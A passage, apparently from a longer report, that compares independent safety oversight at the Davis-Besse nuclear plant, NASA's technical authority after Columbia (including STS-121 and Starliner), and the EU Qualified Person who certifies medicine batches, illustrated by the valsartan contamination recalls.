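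A report of a leaking flange gives a board much less reason for alarm than a report of a corroding head. The plant's operator, FENOC, concluded in *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002) that inadequate inspection of the head had prevented early detection. Five years later it told the NRC that it had not meant to rule out that it could have found the leak earlier by cleaning the head. While the deposits remained on the head, reviewers could argue about where the acid came from without seeing the metal underneath.

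A FirstEnergy spokesman said that some of the acid probably did come from the flange, and that industry experience suggested such deposits were not necessarily a problem. That is a partial excuse, since *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary from the US Department of Energy, mentions only two earlier cases of such corrosion, both in 1987. But an NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable, and that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to learn enough from experience at other reactors. Studying that experience was one of the main jobs of the independent safety engineering group, but the NRC's 1981 criteria addressed companies applying for a licence, and Davis-Besse already had one.

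Motive was also a problem. In *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, FirstEnergy's investigators blamed "a focus on production, established by management", combined with doing the minimum to satisfy the regulator. The onsite board consisted of people from the plant's management, so it was badly placed to correct this attitude. The board could fail without suppressing a warning if its members accepted the harmless explanation for the deposits, as others at the plant had.

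None of these explanations involves a committee that wanted to shut the reactor down but was overruled. As on the Deepwater Horizon, more authority to stop operations would have made little difference without better evidence or more suspicion. Britain's condition 13 would have made little difference either, because an operator has nothing to report to the regulator if its committee gives no warning. An independent member might have asked why nobody had cleaned the head, but one from another plant might also have believed that boric acid was a routine nuisance.

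The NRC had the power to stop the reactor but didn't use it in time. According to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a group that opposes nuclear power, NRC staff wanted to order the plant to shut down for an inspection. FirstEnergy replied that the plant could safely run until its planned refuelling at the end of March 2002. The NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until 16 February, about six weeks short of the company's planned date. The inspection then found the cavity, a much worse problem than cracked nozzles. NIRS is not a neutral source, but its account is a useful warning against expecting legal power alone to overcome commercial pressure.

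The NRC task force made 51 recommendations. It also criticised the agency for judging the plant's safety performance without considering all the information available.

### Moving the committees out of the licence

The committees were included in the licence partly because of timing. The foreword to ANSI/ANS's *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase* (2012), an industry standard, explains that work on its first edition began in 1969, before formal quality-assurance requirements for plant operation existed. Technical specifications therefore contained many rules that people later regarded as part of quality assurance. Once Appendix B and the NRC's guidance on it were in place, two sets of documents covered some of the same subjects.

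In October 1993 the NRC proposed to remove much of the duplication. In a letter to the industry, *Content of Standard Technical Specifications, Section 5.0, Administrative Controls* (1993), it concluded that only about half of the administrative provisions needed to stay in the model specifications that plants could adopt. Companies could move the rest to documents they controlled, such as the quality-assurance plan, as long as other regulations adequately governed changes to those documents. An enclosed draft crossed out the section on reviews and audits. The NRC said it expected the relocated provisions to be no harder to enforce.

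The NRC had already accepted several forms of independent review before it proposed to move the requirement. Under the text it crossed out, a company could use a standing committee, a temporary committee, a separate department or capable individuals, provided that nobody reviewed their own work.

Plants didn't all change at once. Davis-Besse still had both boards in its technical specifications in October 1998, so the corrosion can't simply be blamed on their removal. In a June 1999 Federal Register notice, the NRC still told its staff to consider whether a company had organised a safety engineering group acceptably, though it added that compliance with the review plan was not compulsory.

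The industry later wanted to go further. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee*, a 2016 bulletin from the industry's US trade association, recommends that companies make the change in three phases. A company first removes the formal licensing requirement for an offsite committee. Over the next two phases, it reduces the committee to what is needed to meet the independent oversight objective set by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety organisation. The stated aim is an external oversight process that efficiently gives an accurate picture of the plant's performance and lets companies plan and target the committee's work more freely.

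There is a reasonable case for this. A committee that has to review a fixed list of documents may spend its meetings on routine papers and have little time for the one that matters. Rules in a licence are also slow to change. Toledo Edison, which then ran Davis-Besse, applied in January 1986 for an amendment to reorganise some of its reviews, and the NRC didn't issue it until March 1988. The NRC wasn't responsible for all of that delay, because the company clarified its application four times.

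On the other hand, an offsite committee is an easy target for savings, because its costs are easier to see than its benefits. If the licence requires the committee, a manager who finds it irritating has to persuade the NRC before cutting it back. INPO's objective may be demanding, but the industry sets it for itself, and a company under financial pressure may read "what is necessary" narrowly.

Davis-Besse complicates the case both for and against putting detailed rules for review boards in a plant's licence. Its licence included such rules and the corrosion still went unnoticed, which suggests that specifying a board's quorum and the subjects it must review doesn't guarantee a thorough review. But FirstEnergy's investigators blamed a habit of doing only the minimum that the rules required, and a company with that habit would probably do even less if the rules required less.

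The rules could also stay in the licence but become more flexible. By 1998 Davis-Besse's specifications no longer listed each onsite board member's job title, and instead required at least six managers, or people reporting directly to managers, from six named disciplines. The company could then reorganise its departments without asking for an amendment each time. Rules for offsite committees could similarly set the essentials, such as a majority of members from outside plant operations, and leave the agenda to the company.

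In 2026 the American committees are based on a mix of company commitments, NRC guidance and industry practice. Appendix B still requires independent quality assurance but doesn't mention a safety review committee, so whether a plant must keep one depends largely on what the company committed to in the plant's licensing documents. The NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (1978) describes one acceptable way to comply with Appendix B during operation, and a company can propose another. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026, states the general principle that the licence holder is primarily responsible for safety.

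Nuclear companies evidently still find review boards worth paying for. Holtec, a US nuclear company, has published biographies of its advisers. One has experience on offsite safety review boards, and another supports the startup review boards at the Crane Clean Energy Center, the renamed surviving reactor at Three Mile Island. But Appendix B has no equivalent of the British duty to tell the regulator about rejected advice, so an American executive can overrule a board without having to explain the decision to the NRC at the time.

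## Did NASA's independent technical authority work after the Columbia accident?

NASA's independent technical authority has partly worked. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave senior engineering and safety officials their own funding and a chain of command outside the programmes they check, an arrangement it calls technical authority. In 2006 the chief engineer and the safety chief both voted against a shuttle launch, and the NASA Administrator overruled them, as the rules allowed. The new system made objections harder to ignore, but it didn't let anyone stop a flight that the Administrator wanted. Events since 2024 have also raised doubts about how independent it still is.

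### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

Columbia burned up on re-entry in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the wing. Launch videos showed the foam hitting the shuttle, and a team of engineers asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit to judge the damage. Shuttle managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown the hole.

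The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA had reversed the proper burden of proof, because people who run dangerous operations should have to show that the operations are safe. NASA officials initially told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the board found that the safety staff on the teams that assessed the foam strike and managed the flight had been largely silent.

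NASA's funding arrangements help to explain the silence. Each programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from the safety offices at the agency's regional centres, so the shuttle programme was paying the people whose job was to check it. A safety engineer who kept finding reasons to delay a launch would have been annoying the programme that paid for their work.

Safety staff also had a weak position in the organisation. The shuttle programme manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had a safety staff of one. A division chief at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four roles at once across the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters. He organised headquarters' safety review before each launch and also advised the programme on safety, so he was partly reviewing his own work. Safety staff lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, so they could only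 accept the programme's analysis or argue against it in a meeting where the other side nearly always knew more.

The programme also controlled waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a technical requirement. NASA's list of shuttle parts and hazards included 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. About three-quarters of these had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years. A waiver can be reasonable when engineers have no better part to install, but the managers who granted waivers were also responsible for the launch schedule, so they had a reason to keep granting them.

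A presidential commission had already recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programmes after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. NASA set up an office at headquarters, but its head had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency, and much of the money still came from the programmes. Congress's audit office recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA had still not introduced it when Columbia was lost in 2003.

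### What the board recommended

Under Recommendation 7.5-1, NASA would establish an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and be "the sole waiver-granting authority for all technical standards". It would analyse hazards, verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch, and decide "what is and is not an anomalous event". Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under a separate recommendation, the headquarters safety office would have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's whole safety organisation.

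An independent authority with the power to decide what counts as an anomaly might have made a difference to Columbia. Foam had struck shuttles for years, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance issue, so they no longer saw it as a reason to stop flying.

The board took much of this design from the US Navy. In the programme that runs the Navy's nuclear reactors, the engineers in charge of the technical requirements are responsible for safety, and the people who manage cost and schedule can't waive those requirements. The programme's director serves for at least eight years, which makes it harder to replace one who causes delays. The programme had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. But its staff also trained relentlessly and routinely sought out minority opinions, so we can't tell from the record how much the separation of powers contributed.

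The board's other evidence has a similar weakness. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, independently checked US Air Force rockets before launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with these checks and 14.6% for commercial launches. The checks may well have helped, but the two groups of launches could also have differed in their rockets, budgets and customers.

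### What NASA built

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board required only a detailed plan for the new authority before the shuttles could fly again, but by the spring of 2005 NASA had already given individual engineers "warrants", which put each of them in charge of particular technical decisions. They couldn't pass an awkward question to a committee. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported private complaints about how long these engineers were taking to evaluate the next flight, although the chairman of the shuttle's mission management team praised their evaluation as serious and independent. A group that reviewed NASA's preparations for the flight concluded, in a status report published by SpaceRef, that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations.

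NASA then reorganised the system. NASA (2013) says its governance changed in 2005 and that both technical authority and the protection of dissent came from the Columbia findings. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, under the later rules people have technical authority only if they can trace it through formal delegations back to the Administrator, and their pay can't come from the programme they oversee.

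The system now has three lines of authority, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. NASA (2020) describes them in its governance handbook, which it last revised in December 2023 and which had a printed expiry date of January 2025. In the engineering and safety lines, authority passes from the Administrator to the Associate Administrator, NASA's most senior civil servant, then to the chief engineer or the safety chief, then to the centre directors, and finally to selected individuals at each centre. The medical line runs through the chief health and medical officer.

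The handbook differs from the board's recommendations in several ways.

| | Columbia board, 2003 | NASA handbook, 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers | Only the technical authority can grant them | The technical authority rules on waivers of its own requirements, but higher management can overrule it |
| Funding | Directly from headquarters | Independent of the programmes |
| Command of safety staff | Headquarters safety office, directly | Safety authority passes through the centre directors |
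| Responsibility for safety | The technical authority identifies and controls hazards | The programme manager is ultimately responsible; the technical authority provides oversight |

Suppose a programme wants to fly a valve that engineers have tested at a lower pressure than NASA's standard requires. The programme manager can't accept the lower figure on their own authority. The organisation that set the standard must approve the exception, unless it has formally delegated that power, and officials from both the programme and the institutional side must concur. Managers at the next level up must be told about the request, and they can overturn an approval or a refusal. This is a real check because a refusal forces the programme to take its case to someone more senior, though the refusal stands only if nobody higher up overrules it.

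The funding rule also has a limit. According to NASA slides, a project can still pay for its own lead safety engineer, who then supports the technical authority but doesn't hold any of it. The rule therefore protects the official who makes the ruling, but some of the people who gather the facts may still depend on the project for their salaries.

### How a dissent reaches the Administrator

Under NASA's handbook, employees can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or raise a "Formal Dissent". A Formal Dissent is for a decision that someone believes is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review.

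The dissenter must ask for the disagreement to be recorded. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on and their positions, reasons and recommendations, and present them together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is unhappy with the result can appeal to each higher level in turn, up to the Administrator. Any official who overrules a lower-level decision must explain why to the person who raised the issue and to the officials above. A centre director can ask for a faster hearing.

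This would have let the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia formally dissent when their request was refused, and their managers would have had to defend that refusal to someone senior. The engineers would have needed to show only that there were good reasons to look, not that the wing was damaged.

The handbook forbids retribution, but dissenters still need some courage, because they must attach their names to the complaint and may have to argue it with one boss after another. The dissent must also have a "clear and sound rationale". This requirement is a sensible guard against endless appeals, but it makes the procedure harder to use for an engineer who has only a bad feeling. The handbook's steps don't include pausing the disputed work during an appeal.

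### The launch of STS-121

In June 2006 NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery on STS-121, the second shuttle flight since the Columbia accident. Engineers had removed the section of foam that worried them most, but they were still concerned about 37 smaller pieces, called "ice-frost ramps", which covered brackets on the fuel tank. NPR reported that each weighed about a pound and a half (Kestenbaum, 2006).

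NASA tried to redesign the ramps. Spaceflight Now reported that a large chunk of the new ramp blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old one lost only a little foam under similar conditions. NASA's engineers couldn't agree on what to do. In April the Administrator, Michael Griffin, settled the disagreement by announcing that Discovery would fly with the old ramps while work on a better design continued, according to SpaceNews.

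Many engineers wanted to rate the danger as "probable/catastrophic". Harwood (2006) explained in *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks* that this meant foam from the ramps would probably cause a catastrophe at some point in the shuttles' 17 remaining flights. It didn't mean that Discovery itself would probably be lost.

The formal decision came at the flight readiness review, a two-day meeting that ended on 17 June. About 20 senior officials voted. Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, voted "no go". NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that a propulsion engineering group drawn from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable.

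O'Connor and Scolese declined to concur when they signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness, the document that clears a shuttle for launch. Spaceflight Now noted that no shuttle had previously flown with a system that NASA formally classed as an "unacceptable risk". But *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reported that both men also wrote by hand on the certificate that they didn't oppose Griffin's decision to go ahead. They were worried about losing the shuttle. If foam damaged it, the astronauts could shelter in the International Space Station until another shuttle brought them home. The two men's joint *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (O'Connor and Scolese, 2006) repeated that NASA ought to redesign the ramps first but that the crew could return safely.

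Griffin publicly rejected the "probable/catastrophic" rating. In *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, he says he did not see this as "a crew loss situation", because foam damage wouldn't stop the shuttle from reaching orbit. He also defended taking the schedule into account, as NASA planned to retire the shuttles in 2010. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Chief Betting on Safe Shuttle Liftoff*, he saw making such judgements as what taxpayers paid him to do.

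### Was the override a failure?

Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, but that is weak evidence about who was right. If "probable" meant a 50% chance of at least one catastrophe in 17 flights, with the same risk on each, the risk on any single flight would be about 4%. Discovery would therefore have had about a 96% chance of avoiding a catastrophe even if O'Connor and Scolese were right.

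The system fell short of the standard set in the board's report. The board wanted the technical authority to verify launch readiness, and it thought an independent safety function should be able to shut down preparations for a flight. At NASA in 2006, the two officials closest to that role, O'Connor and Scolese, refused to concur, but preparations continued. Griffin had announced his decision two months before the review, so by the time they voted, he would have had to reverse himself in public to agree with them.

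The decision to override also fell to someone who had to consider the schedule. Griffin wasn't the shuttle programme manager, but he answered to the White House and Congress for everything NASA did, including when the shuttles would retire. The technical authority kept cost and schedule out of the first decision, but the appeal made them a factor again.

However, the safety chief's objection to STS-121 was in the newspapers before the launch, whereas safety staff had been largely silent about Columbia in 2003. The programme couldn't settle the dispute by itself, so the head of the agency had to take personal responsibility for overruling his own experts, and he knew what they thought. NASA also had a rescue plan in case they were right, but the agency had no proven replacement for the ramps, so a rescue shuttle would probably have flown with the same design.

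A veto might even have made the two men less candid. They thought the ramps were unacceptable but that the crew would survive, and they could write both opinions on the certificate. If a "no go" had automatically stopped the flight, they would have had to decide whether a risk to the shuttle alone justified a long delay, with no working redesign expected soon. They might have voted "go" and kept their reservations to themselves.

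STS-121 is therefore good evidence that NASA's leaders could hear an objection from independent officials, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the safety chief thinks the astronauts will die and the Administrator disagrees. Under NASA's rules, that dispute also goes to the Administrator.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024 for a mission that NASA had planned to last eight to 14 days. Some of the capsule's thrusters overheated on the way, and although most recovered enough for it to dock, engineers didn't understand why they had failed. That summer, NASA and Boeing managers repeatedly said Starliner could bring the crew home in an emergency, while officials ordered extensive tests.

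NASA eventually decided to bring the capsule back empty. According to a NASA release, it landed in New Mexico in September after 93 days, and Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

That was the cautious choice, but NASA also had an unusually good alternative. The astronauts were safe on the station, and NASA, like the water utility crews, could hand the job to someone else, in this case another company with a spacecraft that could bring them back. The outcome doesn't show that technical authority would have prevailed if Starliner had been the only way home.

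Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. At first, in February 2025, the panel commended NASA's handling of the Boeing Starliner mission, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. That same month, five months after the capsule landed, NASA appointed an independent team to investigate.

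The investigators finished in November 2025, and NASA published their report the following February. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing and certification, mistakes by leaders and "cultural breakdowns", which together posed unacceptable risks to the crew. NASA's new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, declared the flight a "Type A mishap", the agency's most serious category, which also includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia. He said NASA should have done so at the start, and ClickOrlando (2026) reported that he blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on track. In December 2025, members of the safety panel had also said that NASA should have formally declared a mishap during the flight.

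The panel could consistently praise the decision to bring Starliner back empty and criticise the failure to declare a mishap. But the criticism is serious, because the Columbia board had wanted to take the power to decide what counts as abnormal away from programmes. An official who opposes a launch can at least vote against it at a meeting, but there may be no comparable point at which someone has to object when managers put off calling an event a mishap.

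The pressure came partly from NASA's goal of having two companies that could carry astronauts, as well as from a wish to save time or money. *NASA Releases Starliner CFT Investigation Report* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports Isaacman as saying that the agency had let this goal influence its decisions. Having two companies is partly a safety measure, and in this case the other company brought the crew home. NASA therefore had a good long-term reason to keep Boeing in the programme, but that reason may have made it harder to admit how badly this flight had gone.

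NASA has not rushed Starliner back into service since then. Its next flight, which will be uncrewed, still had no firm date in June 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*.

### Technical authority in 2026

In its annual report for 2025, released in February 2026, the safety panel listed technical authority among the connected causes of NASA's biggest challenges. According to NASA's summary, the other causes were the workforce, budgets, the way the agency buys spacecraft and the growing complexity of human spaceflight.

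NASA increasingly buys rides on spacecraft that companies own, and the panel warned that such contracts make it less clear who is accountable for safety. SpaceQ reported that budget cuts were also reducing the agency's staff to its smallest size since 1960. Like Columbia's safety staff, engineers with fewer colleagues and less knowledge of a company's design find it harder to know when to refuse a waiver, even if they have full formal power to do so.

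In May 2026 Isaacman reorganised the agency. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) reported that Amit Kshatriya, the Associate Administrator, would also become chief engineer. NASA said that this would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions". The arrangement has some merit, because a programme manager would find it hard to dismiss a chief engineer who is also the top civil servant. Kshatriya is also no longer in the direct chain of command of the directorates that run the missions, which now report to the Administrator instead.

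But under the handbook, engineering authority passes from the Associate Administrator to the chief engineer, and those are now the same person. If the handbook's rules still apply, an engineer who loses an argument with the chief engineer has one fewer independent person to appeal to before reaching the Administrator. The safety chief's authority also comes through the Associate Administrator, so two of the three lines of authority now run through one official. That official is also NASA's chief operating officer, whom the handbook makes responsible for reviewing whether programmes are keeping to their plans.

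The safety chief's position was also less secure than usual for part of this period. Nathan Vassberg had been acting chief since December 2025, and NASA Watch (2026) did not report his permanent appointment until August. An acting official can still object, but is easier to replace than a permanent one and may want the permanent job.

In 2006, Griffin heard "no go" from a safety chief and a chief engineer who held separate posts, and neither was also the agency's chief operating officer. An Administrator facing a similar decision today would get engineering advice from someone who also has to keep NASA's programmes on plan. This doesn't mean that Kshatriya or Vassberg would approve an unsafe flight.

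## How does one person control the release of each medicine batch in Europe?

In the European Union, a manufacturer can't lawfully release a batch of medicine until a named professional, the Qualified Person, has certified it. Even the company's chief executive can't release a batch that no Qualified Person will certify, whereas NASA's Administrator could overrule the two officials who voted against a shuttle launch. The law does much less to stop the company from replacing a Qualified Person who refuses. Certification also confirms only that a batch meets its approved requirements. In 2018, certified blood-pressure tablets turned out to contain a probable carcinogen that the required tests didn't cover.

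### Who may sign

The Qualified Person's role is based on Articles 48 to 52 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the EU's general law on medicines for people. Nobody may manufacture medicines in the EU, or import them from outside it, without a licence from a national regulator. To get one, a company must have the services of at least one Qualified Person and give the regulator supporting details. The regulator can ask for more information about that person before it decides. The standard EU licence form includes an annex naming the site's Qualified Persons, so the regulator knows in advance who will sign for batches.

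A Qualified Person normally needs a university degree of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover 12 basic subjects, including toxicology and microbiology. The candidate also needs two years' experience testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer, or six months if they have a six-year degree.

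Countries apply these conditions with some flexibility. According to *Danish Authority updated Document on Requirements for a QP*, the Danish Medicines Agency may accept a candidate who hasn't studied every listed subject, depending on which medicines the person will certify. This seems reasonable, since a specialist in vaccines may have little use for pharmacognosy, the study of medicines from plants and animals.

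The Qualified Person works for the manufacturer and, unlike the company employees who certify aircraft in the United States, doesn't act on the regulator's behalf.

### Certifying a batch of tablets

Suppose a factory in Ireland makes 500,000 blood-pressure tablets. The regulator has already approved the medicine in a marketing authorisation, which sets out how the company must make it, which tests the company must run and which results are acceptable. The Qualified Person must ensure that this batch was made and checked as the law and that authorisation require.

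The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, sets out how one person, the Qualified Person, controls the release of each medicine batch. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, a trade news item, gives its starting date as 15 April 2016 and describes two groups of duties. The Qualified Person must handle a few matters personally, such as checking that the factory's licence covers the product and recording the certification. Colleagues can do the work for 21 others, including checks on starting materials. The Qualified Person may rely on the company's quality system for these, but should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

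The Qualified Person has to delegate some of the work, because one person can't watch every tablet being pressed, and the active substance may come from a factory on another continent. As a result, the Qualified Person mostly judges other people's records. If those records are wrong or incomplete, the Qualified Person may have no reason to block the batch, despite having the strongest veto in the company.

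The approved process for these tablets requires workers to dry the granules for 50 to 60 minutes, but a timer fails and the dryer runs for 75. The operator reports the deviation, and an engineer replaces the faulty timer. Too much heat could break down the active substance, so the laboratory measures the main breakdown product and finds 0.2%, within the 0.5% that the authorisation allows.

Under Annex 16, the Qualified Person may consider certifying this batch because the deviation was unexpected and the ingredients and tablets still meet their registered specifications. The company must first investigate the cause and assess whether the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible, and the batch stays in quarantine in the meantime. The company should also consider adding the batch to its stability programme, in which chemists test stored samples over the medicine's shelf life, since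 tablets that pass today might deteriorate faster than usual.

If the laboratory had found 0.6%, the Qualified Person could not have certified the batch, however good the explanation. Nor could they certify a batch made with a deliberate change to the authorised process. If the production manager decides that 75 minutes works better, the company has to ask the regulator to amend the authorisation before it adopts the new time. Otherwise a company could change its process one "deviation" at a time, much as the shuttle programme accumulated thousands of waivers.

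If the Qualified Person is satisfied, they certify the batch in a register, and the warehouse can then move it into saleable stock. The company must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years.

The Qualified Person's decision is much narrower than a vote on a shuttle launch. The regulator has already decided that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, so the Qualified Person only decides whether this batch conforms. If they refuse to release it, the company usually loses one batch rather than the whole product. The narrow question and the limited loss probably make it easier for companies to accept a veto and for an employee to use one.

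### An employee whom the employer can't overrule

The manufacturer chooses and pays the Qualified Person. America's nuclear rules require independence from cost and schedule, but Articles 48 to 52 contain no similar requirement. The articles don't forbid a bonus for releasing batches on time, and an owner with the right qualifications can serve as their own Qualified Person.

The Qualified Person's independence comes mainly from the legal effect of their signature. A batch cannot be released until they sign, just as work cannot pass a nuclear hold point until someone consents. A manager who wants a batch released therefore has to persuade a professional to sign, and that professional knows an inspector may later read the file.

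The duty is also personal. Under Article 51 of the European Parliament and Council directive, it applies "without prejudice to" the person's relationship with the manufacturer, so an employment contract doesn't cancel it. Each country must enforce the duty through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. A country may also let its authorities suspend a Qualified Person temporarily as soon as disciplinary or administrative proceedings begin.

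That threat can help an honest Qualified Person, who can cite it to an impatient manager much as gas workers could cite a stop-work policy. It also partly offsets the employer's influence, because a Qualified Person who signs carelessly risks their own career.

A Qualified Person who certifies a defective batch may face proceedings, while one who needlessly rejects a good batch has probably not breached any duty in Article 51. This gives Qualified Persons a reason to be cautious, which is sensible when the medicine is easy to replace. But when patients have no alternative, an unnecessary rejection can harm them too.

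### Replacing someone who refuses

The directive doesn't stop a company from dismissing a Qualified Person who refuses to certify a batch, but it makes the dismissal awkward. The company must have a Qualified Person "permanently and continuously" at its disposal, so if it dismisses the only one, it can't release anything until it finds another. It must also tell the regulator immediately if it replaces a Qualified Person unexpectedly. An inspector who hears that someone left a week after a disputed batch has reason to ask whether the dispute led to the departure, and can enter the premises at any time to find out.

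The new Qualified Person has the same personal duty. They will find the report about the dryer in the batch records, and they would be risking their career by signing to please a manager they have just met. A company can probably find someone more relaxed about borderline cases, but it will have more trouble finding someone who will sign for a batch that plainly failed a test.

These protections leave several gaps. The company has to report the replacement, but Articles 40 to 53 don't require it to give reasons or wait for the regulator's consent. National employment law may help a dismissed employee, but a contractor whose agreement isn't renewed probably has less protection. A large company may also employ several Qualified Persons, and those articles don't prevent a manager from taking a batch that one has refused to another. That may be legitimate, since the first could have misread the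 evidence, but it lets the company look for the most lenient opinion without dismissing anyone.

The regulator may never learn that a Qualified Person refused a batch, because the register records certified batches and the articles don't require the company to report a refusal. The company can't overrule its Qualified Person, but it can look for another without explaining the disagreement. British nuclear operators, by contrast, can overrule their safety committees but must tell the regulator if they intend to. Requiring medicine companies to report any batch that one Qualified Person refused and another certified would close much of this gap with little extra work.

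### The reform of 2026

The EU has rewritten its medicines law but kept the Qualified Person's role largely unchanged. The European Parliament approved the reform on 25 November 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then still had to sign and publish the new directive, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*. Many of the new provisions will apply only 24 months after publication, according to the law firm Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), so the 2001 rules will probably govern most batches until at least late 2028.

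The Council of the European Union's compromise text, dated February 2026, keeps the personal duty, the register and the rule about unexpected replacements. It moves the conditions of qualification to an annex, which *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* says brings no "real relief". A Qualified Person must live and work in the EU and have practical experience relevant to the products they certify. If a country suspends a Qualified Person, the suspension applies to every manufacturing licence concerned. This matters most for contractors who serve several companies, because they couldn't keep certifying for the others.

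The largest addition concerns decentralised manufacturing, in which smaller sites carry out some of the production or testing under the control of a central site. The central site's Qualified Person will have to supervise the smaller sites, audit them regularly and visit them from time to time. The company must provide resources in proportion to the number of sites and the work they do, and give the Qualified Person access to the sites' premises, electronic systems and documents. Safety staff often have too little money and information, and these provisions address both problems.

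For these sites, the Qualified Person and the company that holds the marketing authorisation must also inform regulators without undue delay of anything that affects the quality or safety of the medicines. An employer can't easily forbid the Qualified Person from making a report that the law requires. But the compromise text doesn't extend this duty to refusals at ordinary factories or add a rule against dismissing someone for refusing.

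### The American quality control unit

The United States gives a similar power to a department within each drug manufacturer. Section 211.22 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the responsibility and authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished products. The unit also reviews production records and makes sure the company has fully investigated any errors. In the dryer case, it would examine much the same evidence as the Irish Qualified Person.

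A department can keep working when one person is ill, several specialists can share a difficult decision, and a manager would have to pressure more than one of them. But responsibility is easier to blur. The federal definition lets the company designate any person or part of its organisation as the unit, and no individual needs the specific degree that Europe requires. If the unit approves a bad batch, each member can say that a colleague checked the important part.

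In Europe the person who signs for a batch has a personal duty, while American law places some personal responsibility on senior executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rodents in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the violation. The statute he was convicted under also covers medicines, so a drug company executive has a personal reason to listen to the quality unit.

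The American quality control unit must approve or reject the company's procedures and specifications when these affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. This power is broader than any that Article 51 gives a Qualified Person, because the unit has formal authority to judge whether the company's standard is good enough, as well as whether a batch met it.

### The valsartan recalls

Valsartan is a common treatment for high blood pressure. In July 2018, European regulators began recalling medicines made with valsartan from Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese manufacturer, because the valsartan contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. American recalls followed within days.

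The problem began in November 2011, when Huahai approved a new manufacturing process to increase its yield and lower its costs, according to a November 2018 warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The process used a solvent that contributed to the formation of NDMA. The FDA faulted Huahai for not properly assessing whether the change could create dangerous impurities. Huahai had argued that predicting NDMA would have required more than normal industry practice, and the FDA replied that following normal practice was no excuse.

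The FDA acknowledged in August 2018 that nobody had expected the process to produce NDMA at these levels, so the companies that made tablets from this valsartan wouldn't have been testing for it. A European Qualified Person could therefore have a complete file with satisfactory results for every required test. For medicines imported from outside the EU, the directive generally requires another full analysis within the EU. But that analysis also follows the marketing authorisation, so a second laboratory could repeat all the required tests and still miss the NDMA.

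Patients' complaints were also unlikely to reveal it. The European Medicines Agency estimated in August 2018 that there could be one extra case of cancer for every 5,000 patients who took the highest dose of the affected medicines every day for seven years. A doctor could not tell that case from the cancers that patients develop anyway.

More independence would not have helped a Qualified Person who had never heard of the danger. Formal authority over specifications doesn't seem to be enough either, because American quality control units had it and the contaminated tablets still reached patients. In both systems, somebody had to suspect that the new process could form NDMA before anyone could write a test for it. A certificate for an AI model would also depend on which dangers the testers had thought of.

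In June 2018 a customer complained to Huahai about an unexplained peak on a chart from a routine test for leftover solvents, and the peak proved to be NDMA. A chemist could see the peak on the chart, but a Qualified Person who saw only the word "pass" in a summary would have had nothing to question. Annex 16 allows Qualified Persons to rely on other people's work, but this case is a good reason for them to look at some of the raw data themselves.

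In September 2019 the European Medicines Agency asked companies to review whether nitrosamines, the family of chemicals that includes NDMA, could be present in any of their medicines with chemically synthesised active substances. Once a medicine's specification contains a limit for NDMA, a Qualified Person can't certify a batch that exceeds it.

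## What did bank chief risk officers gain after 2008?

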